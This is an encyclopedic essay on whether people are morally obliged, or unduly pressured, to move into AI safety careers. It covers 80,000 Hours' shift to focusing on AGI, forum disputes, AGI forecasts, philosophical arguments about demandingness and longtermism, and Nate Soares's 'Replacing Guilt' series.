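# Demandingness and moral pressure to switch careers into AI safety

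## How people are urged to work on AI risk

AI safety work aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Some people who do it study how to keep AI systems from behaving dangerously, while others draft laws, secure computers, recruit staff or write for the public. For about a decade, a small group of writers and organisations has urged people in other occupations to move into this work, and some have called doing so a duty. Critics, many from the same circles, reply that nobody has a duty to pursue a particular career, or that such appeals wear down the people who take them most seriously.

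Most of the argument takes place within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good with limited time and money. Its members write on two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The movement also does a good deal of work outside AI. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) points to bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A, and cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell of about 340,000 lives saved. Olvera adds that many members, including some in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

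People often become interested in AI risk through longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. Longtermists give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value, because such an event would cut off everything that might have come later. But people who expect dangerous AI systems within ten years can worry about the harm to people alive today without accepting longtermism.

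Advisers treat career choice as a moral matter mainly because a career takes up so many hours. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, said its name comes from working 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. Todd complained that talk about doing good is mostly about fair-trade shopping or turning off the lights. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, he looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person makes the most difference there.

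That test ranks problems but doesn't show who should work on them. Personal fit is how well a person's abilities, interests and circumstances suit a job, compared with the other jobs they could do. Counterfactual impact is the difference someone makes compared with what would have happened without them. A mediocre researcher who takes a post ahead of a better applicant may have a negative counterfactual impact, no matter how important the post is.

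Moral philosophers have terms for the other half of the dispute, which is about how much anyone may ask of others. Demandingness is how much a moral view requires people to give up, and the demandingness objection is that a view that requires too much is mistaken. An act is supererogatory if it is good but not required, such as running into a burning house to save a stranger. Scrupulosity is persistent, distressing worry that one is failing morally, out of proportion to anything one has done.

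"You should work on AI safety" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often conflate them. It can rank AI safety as the career open to you that would do the most good. It can assert a duty, so that you do wrong by choosing another job. Or it can work mainly as social pressure, through praise for those who switch and coolness towards those who don't. Someone can accept the ranking and deny the duty, on the ground that taking the best career is supererogatory (good but not required). Deriving the duty from the ranking takes a further premise about how much morality can require. A student can also feel the pressure when nobody has asserted a duty. Evidence that the appeal makes people miserable would not show that the ranking is wrong, and the misery would not be excused just because the ranking is correct.

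### What 80,000 Hours asks of its readers

The most prominent appeal comes from 80,000 Hours, which offers free articles, a podcast, one-to-one advice and a job board. In the current version, *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, the organisation first says that not everyone should work on this, because some readers lack the flexibility for a large change, some would suit a job on another problem far better, and some find the arguments unconvincing or the best way to help too uncertain. But the organisation thinks most people reading should "seriously consider dropping what they're doing" to help advanced AI go well.

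80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* (2025) makes a fuller argument. It argues that AI that can do much of scientific research may arrive by about 2030. This could bring a century of technological change in a decade, and with it new weapons, seizures of power or a loss of human control. It adds that fewer than 10,000 people work full-time on these risks, and that there are now concrete jobs, many of them open to people without technical training. It concludes that a reader who can find a role that fits has probably found the "highest expected impact thing you can do".

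Part of that case addresses the worry about guessing wrong. If transformative AI comes within five years, the argument goes, the person who switched will have taken part in one of the most important transitions in history; if it doesn't, they can return to their old path, having learned about a technology that will matter anyway. This is a fair point for a software engineer with savings, but much weaker for someone who gives up a medical residency or a tenure-track post, because those paths are hard to rejoin. The article does not account for that difficulty.

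Taken literally, all of this only ranks career options. The "should" applies to considering a switch, and the ranking applies only if the reader finds a role that fits. Still, asking most readers to consider leaving their current work puts the burden of explanation on those who stay. Among other, similar appeals, Campos's *Longtermists should work on AI* also asks its readers to "strongly consider" the work.

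Some people who urge others to take up AI careers also try to ease the pressure. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky recommends AI-risk jobs but warns against rushing into one that is a mediocre fit, and against a "time to be a hero" attitude. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for 80,000 Hours in late November, Wiblin (2026) calls a full-time switch "fantastic" but immediately concedes that most people can't make one. The article suggests that they take on smaller tasks, such as speaking candidly to friends and colleagues, posting their views online and contacting elected representatives, and tells them to pick one and start this week.

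### The 2025 decision to focus on AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it also researched and promoted careers in other fields. It gave up most of that work in 2025, when *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced that the organisation's proactive effort would go to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. The announcement gave three main reasons. As first posted on the EA Forum, it called AGI by 2030 "plausible". It also said that laws and norms around the technology were not yet settled, and that little work had gone into reducing the risks, while the organisation had a chance to bring more people to that work.

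80,000 Hours kept its old articles and podcasts online, continued to list non-AI roles on its job board (with a higher bar for inclusion), and went ahead with publishing its general career guide as a book. It also said that it still did not think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. But it ended almost all new research on careers unconnected with AI, along with some of its work on building the EA community. It acknowledged that other fields would be more neglected as a result, and invited others to found advice services for them.

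Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' announcement referred to AGI by 2030. According to a footnote, it now refers to AGI within the next decade because staff had come to think AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. The organisation kept its strategy despite the later forecast. In May, 80,000 Hours (2026) described AI risks as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin", including AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of human power and AI-enabled biological threats. It also called itself cause-neutral, meaning that it would change its work if it stopped believing this. The organisation had also been growing, and its *Half-year update* reported 50 staff and a new edition of the career guide, due that month from Penguin Random House, with two added chapters on AI.

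### Objections and replies

In a comment on the forum announcement, Rocky regretted losing an adviser for people with many different priorities. Rocky argued that small newcomers would struggle to replace thirteen years of trust, search ranking and refinement, and that even someone who expects AGI within five years should want nuclear and biosecurity specialists doing their best work now. Rocky proposed launching the AI project under a new name and keeping the old organisation, even with a very small staff. Cody, replying for 80,000 Hours, said that staff had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that the existing site did not convey the urgency they felt and they wanted to be honest about their views. Honesty is a good reason to state a ranking prominently, but less obviously a reason to stop researching lower-ranked problems. The organisation defends that decision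 with its other argument, that it lacked the staff to cover even AI well.

Another commenter objected to the announcement's upbeat tone, writing that 80,000 Hours showed little sign of knowing that the decision would hurt people who had spent their careers on global health or animal welfare, or that it might well be wrong. The chief executive apologised for the hurt, expressed gratitude for that work and did not want anyone in it to feel bad, but kept to the decision. The charge of too little humility is only partly fair, since 80,000 Hours had called the move a bet that might not pay off. Still, the exchange shows how ranking careers puts pressure on people without anyone intending it. When a leading organisation announces that the best careers are in AI, people in other fields can take it as a judgement on their own. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described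 newcomer thought the decision potentially justified but was wary of how little openness and outside input had gone into it.

untanglerfish, also on the forum, asked for a way back. If short forecasts justify the shift, the organisation should commit in public to reversing it should they fail, for instance if AI investment drops below a stated sum or models miss a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had promised only to identify signs that the plan was going wrong. Its May 2026 strategy repeats the general promise to change course and names no threshold. This objection looks the hardest to answer, particularly after January 2026, when the forecast did move later and the strategy stayed as it was. The organisation could reply that AGI in 2033 would justify the same focus, and perhaps it would, but then readers still cannot tell which date would not.

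A writer on the forum made a broader complaint after seeing people stop calling themselves effective altruists and say simply that they work on AI safety. The writer argued that comparing causes was the core of EA, and that 80,000 Hours was now in effect declaring the comparison finished. This matters to individuals because someone who is well suited to helping animals and driven to do it might do better to choose that work, but would find this out only if causes were still being compared. The writer also feared that people who seek influence in AI in order to do good would gradually forget that goal.

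Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, shared several of these worries but rejected the description of the organisation. Koehler argued that every organisation has to aim at some proxy for doing good, and that 80,000 Hours had replaced its old proxy, career changes in general, with helping people make AGI go well. Koehler said the analysis "is not done", citing several weeks the chief executive had spent comparing AI-assisted coups, the welfare of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). These comparisons all fall within AI, whereas the complaint was about weighing AI against factory farming or malaria. Koehler does want more research of that wider kind. Elsewhere on the forum, Koehler has said that short timelines make it feel as if there is less time for debate and more need to act under uncertainty, and that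 it is reasonable to be sad about the loss.

Todd has responded to the worry that 80,000 Hours makes career-altering recommendations and then changes them. He answered that the best opportunities change as the world does, and that the organisation had been too slow to recommend AI work more strongly after ChatGPT's release.

### Why short forecasts sharpen the appeal

When people expect AGI soon, an appeal to work on AI risk can become an appeal to start now. In 2025, an undergraduate due to graduate in 2028 described this pressure on the EA Forum. The student wrote that malaria and carbon emissions were urgent, but the chance to help with them never seemed about to vanish, so it was reasonable to go to college first. AI seemed different because a doctorate would take until 2031 at the earliest, after many forecasters expected AGI. The student was seriously thinking of dropping out.

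Forecasts have shifted in both directions since then. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, described experts whose estimates grew longer during 2025 and then shortened again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026.

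The group's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was far more drastic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the best human team in the world and no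 AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and call a pause or a marked slowdown "incredibly urgent". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected similar reactions and devoted a section to sceptics.

Within days, Jurkovic (2026) turned the forecast into career advice for people already in the field, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. Jurkovic wrote that most of the field's non-technical workers were on projects unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. They should probably press AI companies or the California government for a slowdown instead, Jurkovic advised, or lobby in Washington if a much worse incident occurs. So even people who have already switched into AI safety can be advised to switch again.

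Very short forecasts raise the stakes of the next year but reduce what a newcomer can do in it. 80,000 Hours tells early-career readers that in most cases they will need one to three years to gain relevant skills, which is longer than the period Jurkovic thinks decisive. The urgency therefore applies most to people who could be useful almost at once, such as an experienced lobbyist, a security engineer or a senior official. When Qureshi (2026) interviewed Todd in May for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd sketched three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argued that a new graduate and a senior official need not bet on the same one, because their leverage is so different. On that reasoning, the undergraduate had less cause to leave college than the forecasts alone suggested. A reply on the forum also favoured staying in college, on the grounds that a degree may become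 more valuable as a signal to employers once AI makes it harder to tell applicants apart with a test.

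## Arguments over whether anyone is obliged to work on AI risk

The undergraduate who considered dropping out was asking which plan would do the most good. It is a separate question whether someone in that position would do wrong by ignoring AI and training as a dentist. On the EA Forum, people have mostly argued about how much those who choose other work owe others an explanation. Academic philosophers have worked on the more general question of whether huge stakes in the far future can make the best option morally obligatory.

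### Ranking careers and asking for reasons

Siméon Campos's appeal to longtermists rests on three premises. The first is that AI will determine how the far future goes. Longtermists want humanity to survive, and they want valuable things such as knowledge, wealth and happy lives to grow early and fast. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, while one with the right goals could speed up that growth enormously. The second premise is that no other cause compares. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that AI was about three times as likely as biological disasters to cause extinction, and Campos thinks even that overstates the biological risk, because a thousand or so survivors might be enough to restart the population. Third, Campos expects few longtermists to be a poor fit for the field, because it can use project managers, fundraisers, novelists and even most longtermist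 biologists.

Campos still allows longtermists to choose other work for personal reasons, because most people value things besides impact and changing career can require large sacrifices. Campos asks only that they not talk themselves into believing that the other work is the most impactful thing they could do. Campos therefore ranks the options by impact but does not assert a duty to switch.

Commenters mostly attacked the claim that nothing else compares. One pointed out that humanity has to survive until AGI arrives, so someone very well suited to nuclear security might reduce existential risk more by staying in that field. Campos answered that there was "no other literal X-risk" and asked for a story, with probabilities, in which nuclear war or a bioweapon kills everyone. Others replied that describing how a pathogen could do so could be dangerous, and that a collapse with survivors could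 prevent a flourishing civilisation from ever returning.

The nuclear specialist is a hard case for Campos even if AI is by far the larger risk, because one person might still contribute most in another field. The premise about fit is meant to show that such people are rare. But a long list of useful skills shows only that AI safety has many kinds of jobs. Campos does not estimate the odds that a particular applicant would get one, or would do it better than the next candidate.

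By contrast, in a forum post addressed to students, an organizer of EA events in San Francisco wrote that it was fine not to work on AI, and that nobody needed to explain themselves or feel bad about it. The organizer had kept meeting recent graduates who introduced themselves by explaining why they were or weren't working on AI. The organizer argued that the movement needed people who knew other industries from the inside, and that students who felt obliged to enter AI risked burnout. In the comments, the organizer admitted to thinking that AI probably had enough people already, and to leaving this out of the post for fear of downvotes.

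Thomas Kwa agreed that some people need not go into AI but said they needed a good reason to stay out. Kwa argued that people trying to do the most good should be able to say why they are passing over any notable option, including alignment work. Kwa also defended the custom of introducing yourself with your cause and your reasons for choosing it, but withdrew that paragraph after thinking about it more. The remaining demand, to have a reason, is much easier to live with than a demand to explain it when introducing yourself.

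One good enough reason not to work on AI, according to an example in the exchange, is being able to make more than 400 times as much progress on a problem 400 times smaller. Someone in that position does more good outside AI if the good a person does is roughly the size of the problem multiplied by the progress they can make on it. A commenter also objected that Kwa's rule applies to many good things, and did not want any one of them to become the default that people must justify declining. The commenter had heard from many people whose brief meetings at EA events turned into unrequested career advice, which often put them off coming back. Kwa was then unsure whether AI should be the default, and suggested that people have a reason for declining each of their ten or so best options.

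I find nothing in Kwa's rule that binds a person who never set out to do the most good.

Someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity and otherwise lives an ordinary life has not taken on that aim, so it would take a different argument to show that declining AI work is a failing on their part.

### Whether a career should affect someone's standing

A related dispute is about whether people in the movement should criticise one another's career choices. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) described overhearing someone at a party tease a friend for working at a large AI safety organisation that was also making AI more capable. Eevee proposed that people criticise organisations freely but leave individuals' career choices alone unless asked, arguing that outsiders rarely know why someone took a job, unrequested advice is annoying, and nobody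 knows which safety strategy will work. Many readers took this as a defence of people who build more capable AI, so Eevee clarified that it was about safety staff at the large AI companies.

Oliver Habryka rejected the norm. He argued that most of a person's effect on the world comes through their career, so their standing in a community devoted to improving the world should depend on it. He would respect people less for working on cutting-edge AI capabilities, but he warned against pressuring anyone with "some kind of implied social consensus". The clarification only partly satisfied him, because a company can attach the word "safety" to a job that mainly earns it money. Another commenter added that a norm against judging individuals would have protected staff at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud.

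Habryka has the stronger argument where a job does serious harm, and the commenters' comparisons (cigarette advertising, drunk driving) all involve serious harm. They don't support thinking less of a nurse or a teacher who declines to work on AI. Yet his general premise, that people's standing should depend on their impact, could easily extend to nurses and teachers, and a newcomer who hears it may not notice that the examples are limited to serious harm.

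### What the far future could demand

Some moral theories give everyone the aim that Kwa took for granted. The usual example is utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever produces the most welfare overall. Critics have long called it too demanding, generally because of what the rich would owe the poor. Andreas Mogensen (2019) argued in *What does the future ask of us?* that they misjudge the problem. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, about 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live, and a utilitarian would put their interests ahead of almost anything else.

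Economists encountered the problem of demandingness earlier, when they asked how much each generation should save. In the model Mogensen uses, savings earn a return, and the only uncertainty is a small constant risk of extinction. With a 4 percent return, a 0.1 percent extinction risk and equal value for equal percentage gains in consumption, each generation should save about 97 percent of its output. Southan's summary of Mogensen's paper gives a range of 50 to 97.5 percent of income. Caring more about inequality lowers the figure, since later generations will probably be richer, but it also raises what today's rich owe today's poor.

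The philosopher Samuel Scheffler would limit such demands by letting people give their own interests extra weight. Mogensen applies this idea to someone who could reduce the risk of extinction by just over a millionth of a percentage point by giving up their life. If 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, that reduction would save more than 100 million lives in expectation, so the person may refuse only if they weigh their own life more than 100 million times as heavily as a stranger's. Changing careers is a smaller sacrifice than dying, so if it reduced the risk by as much, a person would have to give their own interests even more weight to be excused from it.

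The philosopher Liam Murphy proposed that nobody has to do more than their fair share, meaning what they would have to do if everyone did their part. For poverty, this makes the burden light. Mogensen points out that it strengthens the case for sacrificing now to save, because today's savings keep growing if every later generation also saves. But his result may not carry over to AI jobs. If everyone able to help did so, the field would fill up and each person might have little left to do, much as with poverty. Under Murphy's limit, someone could therefore still be free to decline an AI career.

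Other defenders of utilitarianism, including Elizabeth Ashford and Peter Railton, argued that the theory requires so much only because of extreme poverty and bad institutions, and would require far less in a "morally normal" world. The savings model undermines this argument, because everyone within a generation is equally rich and there is no emergency, yet the required sacrifice is still enormous. A commenter on Southan's summary replied that our position is still abnormal because we live unusually early, rapid growth cannot last more than a few thousand years, and most later people will have much less influence over what follows. That may make utilitarianism's demands seem reasonable across history as a whole, but people alive now would still be among the few facing the heaviest demands.

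### From the best option to an obligatory one

A reader can take all this as a reason to reject utilitarianism. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that a duty survives even then. Greaves and MacAskill, in the 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, imagine Adam, a graduate who can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher, and suggest that the considerations favouring AI safety over poverty for a donor may favour it for him too. That concerns only which career is better. To reach an obligation they appeal to the size of the stakes, and the revised *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) sets out the argument as follows:

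- When the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and the agent's claims to favour their own interests are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
- The most important decisions people face today meet those conditions.
- So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

They support the first premise with the example of wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. On the other premise, they grant that a career devoted to the long-term future might involve some sacrifices, but argue that for most people in rich countries these fall far short of the sacrifices morality always lets a person refuse. The 2019 draft lists switching careers alongside living somewhat more frugally. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) conclude that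 "we are morally required" to take up such efforts because the benefits are large and the personal costs comparatively small.

The weakest step seems to be treating a career change as a minor sacrifice. Career advisers say the choice of career matters so much because it governs 80,000 hours of a person's life, which is hard to reconcile with treating the loss of a chosen vocation as minor. The sacrifice could well be small for Adam, who has not started either career and may like both. It probably isn't for a forty-year-old paediatrician, and in that case the argument does not apply, because it requires the sacrifice to be minor.

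The chance that one person makes the difference is also tiny. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of careful spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. At that rate, a $10,000 donation has roughly a one in ten billion chance. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* counts discomfort with acting on such small chances among the most plausible ways the case could fail, though Greaves and MacAskill tentatively trust the calculation for society as a whole.

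In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen challenges the idea that high stakes create a duty. He considers a case in which Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving painful shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think the rescuers should free him, however many viewers lose an hour's enjoyment. If enough small pleasures can add up to more good than Jones's relief, then a vast amount of good can be at stake without anyone having a duty to produce it. Mogensen accepts that this does not settle the question for the far future, where the benefits to each person may be large.

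He takes a distinction from Joshua Gert that is more useful for careers, between a reason's power to justify an act and its power to require it. You may break a lunch date to save a life at great personal risk. You may also stay home playing video games instead of taking that risk, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games. Saving the life is therefore a strong enough reason to justify breaking a promise, but not strong enough to require you to take the risk. Similarly, the stakes of a supererogatory career could justify leaving a job and disappointing colleagues without making it wrong to stay.

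Mogensen uses the distinction to argue that the value of additional happy lives may justify creating them without requiring anyone to do so. Greaves and MacAskill answer a related objection by pointing out that climate policy also changes who will be born, yet governments plainly ought to pursue it. But Mogensen's argument has little force against someone who expects AI to kill people already alive. Those people have ordinary claims to rescue, so the dispute returns to how much a rescuer must give up.

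Richard Yetter Chappell defends Greaves and MacAskill by using "ought" in a looser sense. In *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, he imagines someone who could save a drowning person by pressing a button, with no sacrifice, but declines because it would not advance the cause of music. He argues that even if we let people favour the arts over one life, it would be indecent to favour them over preventing a genocide. He adds that good people want to act well, not just do the minimum, so they should care about the best option whether or not anyone calls it a duty. This is persuasive for choices that require no sacrifice, such as which charity gets a fixed donation. But it also drops much of the claim that critics of career pressure reject, since a person can fall short of Chappell's ideal without wronging anyone.

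### Thorstad's model of existential risk

All these arguments assume that reducing existential risk has enormous value. The philosopher David Thorstad questions that in *High risk, low reward*, using assumptions that most longtermists accept. Suppose each century of human life has value *v*, and in every century humanity faces the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

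*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth only four times as much as the present century if the risk is 20 percent per century, but nearly a thousand times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for what follows, which comes to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives

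*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of a proportional cut in this century's risk does not depend on the risk level, because higher risk makes the cut more effective but shortens the future it protects. Even abolishing this century's risk would be worth one extra century. Thorstad also considers the case where each century is worth more than the last. If value grows in proportion to time, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century, and if it grows with the square of time, four and a half times the present century. Under both kinds of growth, the same proportional cut is worth more when the risk is lower, so pessimism about extinction weakens the case for reducing the risk.

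The main reply is that risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through a dangerous period. Surviving this century could then lead to a long and safe future. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20 percent per century during the dangerous period. The figures are multiples of the present century's value.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
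|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The reply therefore works only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend should spend heavily on surviving it, but someone who faces those odds every day for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, economic growth or settling space would reduce risk far enough and fast enough. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would reduce it, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage other dangers. This is a large omission when his argument is applied to AI safety careers, because many people who urge them expect superintelligence either to destroy humanity or to make it much safer.

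Even on the simple model, AI safety work can do a lot of good. If a century contains ten billion lives, cutting its existential risk by one part in a million has an expected benefit equal to the welfare of ten thousand lives. If the cut is one part in a trillion, the expected benefit is only a hundredth of a life, and lifting a few people out of poverty could easily do more good. So on this model the case for switching careers depends on how much a particular person can achieve, and the size of the future cannot make up for a negligible contribution. Thorstad also allows that the benefits to people alive today may justify some risk reduction.

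### Self-care when time seems short

People who accept a demanding view often defend rest, friendship and hobbies on the ground that exhausted people do worse work. Even a strict utilitarian can accept this defense, but it justifies free time only if there is enough time afterward for better work to make up for the work lost. Suppose a three-month break would make someone 5 percent more productive from then on, so that they would make up the lost work after five years. If they expect the decisive period for AI to end in one year, the same reasoning implies that they should skip the break.

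Defending rest as a way to stay productive still has some force, because sleep improves the next day's work and a breakdown can take away months of work under any forecast. But this defence justifies less rest as timelines shorten, which is when the pressure to keep working is greatest, and it never justified pleasures that do nothing for productivity. A stronger defence is that people may care about their own lives for their own sake, which Scheffler meant to allow by letting them give extra weight to their own interests. Nate Soares, who has spent years working on AI risk, rejects appeals to what people "should" do and wants them to act on what they care about.

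## Guilt as a motive: "Replacing Guilt", surveys and personal accounts

Soares, once a professional programmer, is now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Around 2015, in his twenties, he wrote "Replacing Guilt", a series of about forty short posts for people who motivate themselves with guilt. Most of his examples are ordinary, such as unfinished papers and late nights at the office. He hopes readers who want to improve the world will do it without guilt, and considers it "perfectly fine" if others care about nothing larger than themselves.

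The series begins with listless guilt, the vague unease of someone who isn't doing anything in particular with their life. Pointed guilt is about a specific neglected task, such as a thesis that someone keeps putting off to watch Netflix. Part one tries to turn listless guilt into pointed guilt by helping readers find something they want to change, and argues that nobody needs an excuse to care about things outside their own experience. Part two argues against the sense of obligation behind much pointed guilt.

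Part three is for people who freely decide to do one thing and then do another, which Soares thinks is where most guilt comes from. He tells them to look for the causes and experiment with changing them. Akash, a LessWrong user who took notes on every post, gives the example of someone who starts watching YouTube at 11:30 and means to stop at midnight. The 11:30 decision is the one that matters, because willpower is unlikely to be enough by midnight. In part four, Soares treats the bad state of the world as a source of resolve, and advises readers choosing between bad and worse to pick bad without agonising. Part five describes attitudes that would make guilt seem alien, including what he calls desperation, recklessness and defiance.

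### The argument against "should"

Soares imagines someone who wakes up feeling ill and thinks that they should pick up medicine before work. The reason to go is to feel better during the day. He argues that once the thought becomes a "should", the person loses sight of that reason and treats the errand as a test of character, where not going would be some evidence that they are incompetent or bad. People in this state treat every alternative as infinitely bad, so they can't compare their options and think they must either comply resentfully or be bad.

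Soares's remedy is to state what would happen. If the person went to the pharmacy, they would feel better at work. They can then choose between an awkward errand and a day of feeling ill, and either choice is acceptable. Soares warns against replacing "I should finish this paper" with "I need to finish this paper", because that also hides the alternatives. Some alternatives are terrible, such as losing a scholarship, but people can still weigh a finite loss.

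Soares then recommends never doing anything just because you "should". A friend objected that her room would never get clean if she stopped forcing herself to clean it. He answered that either she would discover she didn't care about a clean room, or part of her would start to worry and she could find a time to clean it because she wanted to. Similarly, he says that someone torn between buying ice cream and giving to a malaria charity probably wants both and can look for a way to have both. Soares admits that some people will give less once they stop feeling obliged, but he expects resentment of supposed duties to cost charities far more. He offers no data for this.

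A hospital doctor could rewrite "I should work on AI safety" in Soares's manner, though Soares does not use this example: "If I left for an AI policy fellowship, I might slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. I would stop treating patients, earn less and perhaps have no job afterwards. If I stay, some of my friends will be disappointed." This separates the size of the risk from the doctor's chance of being useful, about which the doctor may know very little. The friends' disappointment matters, but it is not evidence about which job does more good. Soares has often seen people confuse "my friends expect me to do X" with "I should do X". He also thinks people often say "should" when they mean that they would choose an option if they knew more or thought longer. If that is what the doctor means, it is too early to feel guilty, and the sensible next step is to find out more, perhaps by applying.

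Someone convinced by Greaves and MacAskill believes that declining would be wrong, but the rewriting leaves this belief out of the doctor's list of consequences. Soares denies that some options make you good and others make you bad, and instead ranks options by how far they move you towards your goal. He is right that people decide badly when they can't bear to consider the alternatives. That is a reason not to treat duties as having infinite weight, but most people who believe in duties don't treat them that way, and it doesn't show that nobody has obligations.

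### Whether the demand gets any smaller

As a programmer, Soares often saw colleagues decide on a Friday that one hard push would put a late project back on schedule. They were constantly stressed and worked late into the night. He suspects that such people feel guilty if they stop before they are exhausted, as if effort earned them credit. Soares says that "you lose points for effort", because effort has a downside and is worth making only to get a better result. The aim is to do as much important work as possible over the long run, which usually means stopping well before exhaustion. He still encourages people to push their limits for things worth fighting for, and he isn't recommending a forty-hour week. Like other defences of rest as a way to stay productive, this one justifies less rest as AI timelines shorten.

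In "Replacing Guilt", Nate Soares wants people to be motivated by their own wish to see something done rather than by guilt. He expects them to work harder when they want to than when they feel they must.

"Replacing Guilt" asks less of people who discover that they were only trying to please their friends, since they can drop the project. People who do care about AI risk still have all the work to do, and the last two parts of the series are demanding. As Akash summarises them, readers should refuse to give excuses, even legitimate ones, and should ask what is holding them back if they can't imagine going all out for anything.

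Soares ends by telling readers that they will be measured only by what actually happens. As a standard for judging people, this seems harsher than guilt about effort, because a researcher who works well for ten years on an approach that fails would get no credit. Soares intends it as a relief, because he thinks past failures hold lessons about what to do next but show nothing about "the color of your soul". For committed readers, this removes the punishment but leaves most of the workload, which now comes from their own goals. A scrupulous reader could still turn "did it work?" into another test of character. Soares also doesn't answer Mogensen's argument that the far future may require great sacrifices, because the series is about how people motivate themselves.

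### Objections and readers' experiences

The objection Soares hears most is that people were using their guilt. Some tell him they would do horrible things without it. He compares this to the claim that only belief in God keeps a person from doing wrong, and replies that they would still have their reasons for not hurting anyone.

Others say that guilt helps them learn not to repeat mistakes. Soares partly agrees. He recalls coming home at 23:00, two hours late, without having called, and feeling punched in the gut when he saw his girlfriend sitting worried on the bed. He thinks that first feeling is useful and that people should respond by changing their behaviour at once, but he has never found a use for the days of regret that follow. He adds that if the same mistake keeps happening, people aren't learning from the guilt. He has less to offer people whose friends expect to see them suffer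 for a while, and concedes that recovering quickly can be socially harmful.

Three readers told Soares that he had broken their motivation. One cared less about their work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and the third could no longer use guilt to motivate themselves. Soares replied that he had partly intended this, since he thinks guilt does harm in the long run, but that he wanted to replace guilt, not just remove it. He wrote this before parts four and five of the series, which he meant to supply the replacement. Three readers are too few to show how often this happens, but someone who depends on guilt to keep a job might reasonably want the replacement before giving up the guilt.

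Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, is more cautious. In an interview with Rodriguez (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he used a borrowed term, "dirty fuel", for harsh self-criticism. He said that it often works but does great psychological harm, and that people are understandably scared to give it up. He suggested trying other motives on small, low-stakes tasks first. Rodriguez admitted to feeling that it is "just true" that people who aren't doing more should feel guilty. Rodriguez also admitted to finding rest difficult, partly because of a wish to be admired for working hard.

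Akash rarely feels guilty but was impressed by "Replacing Guilt" and suggested that at least a fifth of the people they know should read the whole series. A commenter replied that such advice had always seemed obvious and that they had never managed to follow any of it. Another LessWrong reviewer liked the message that you are allowed to care about things, but found some of the series poorly executed and warned that what helped one reader might not help others.

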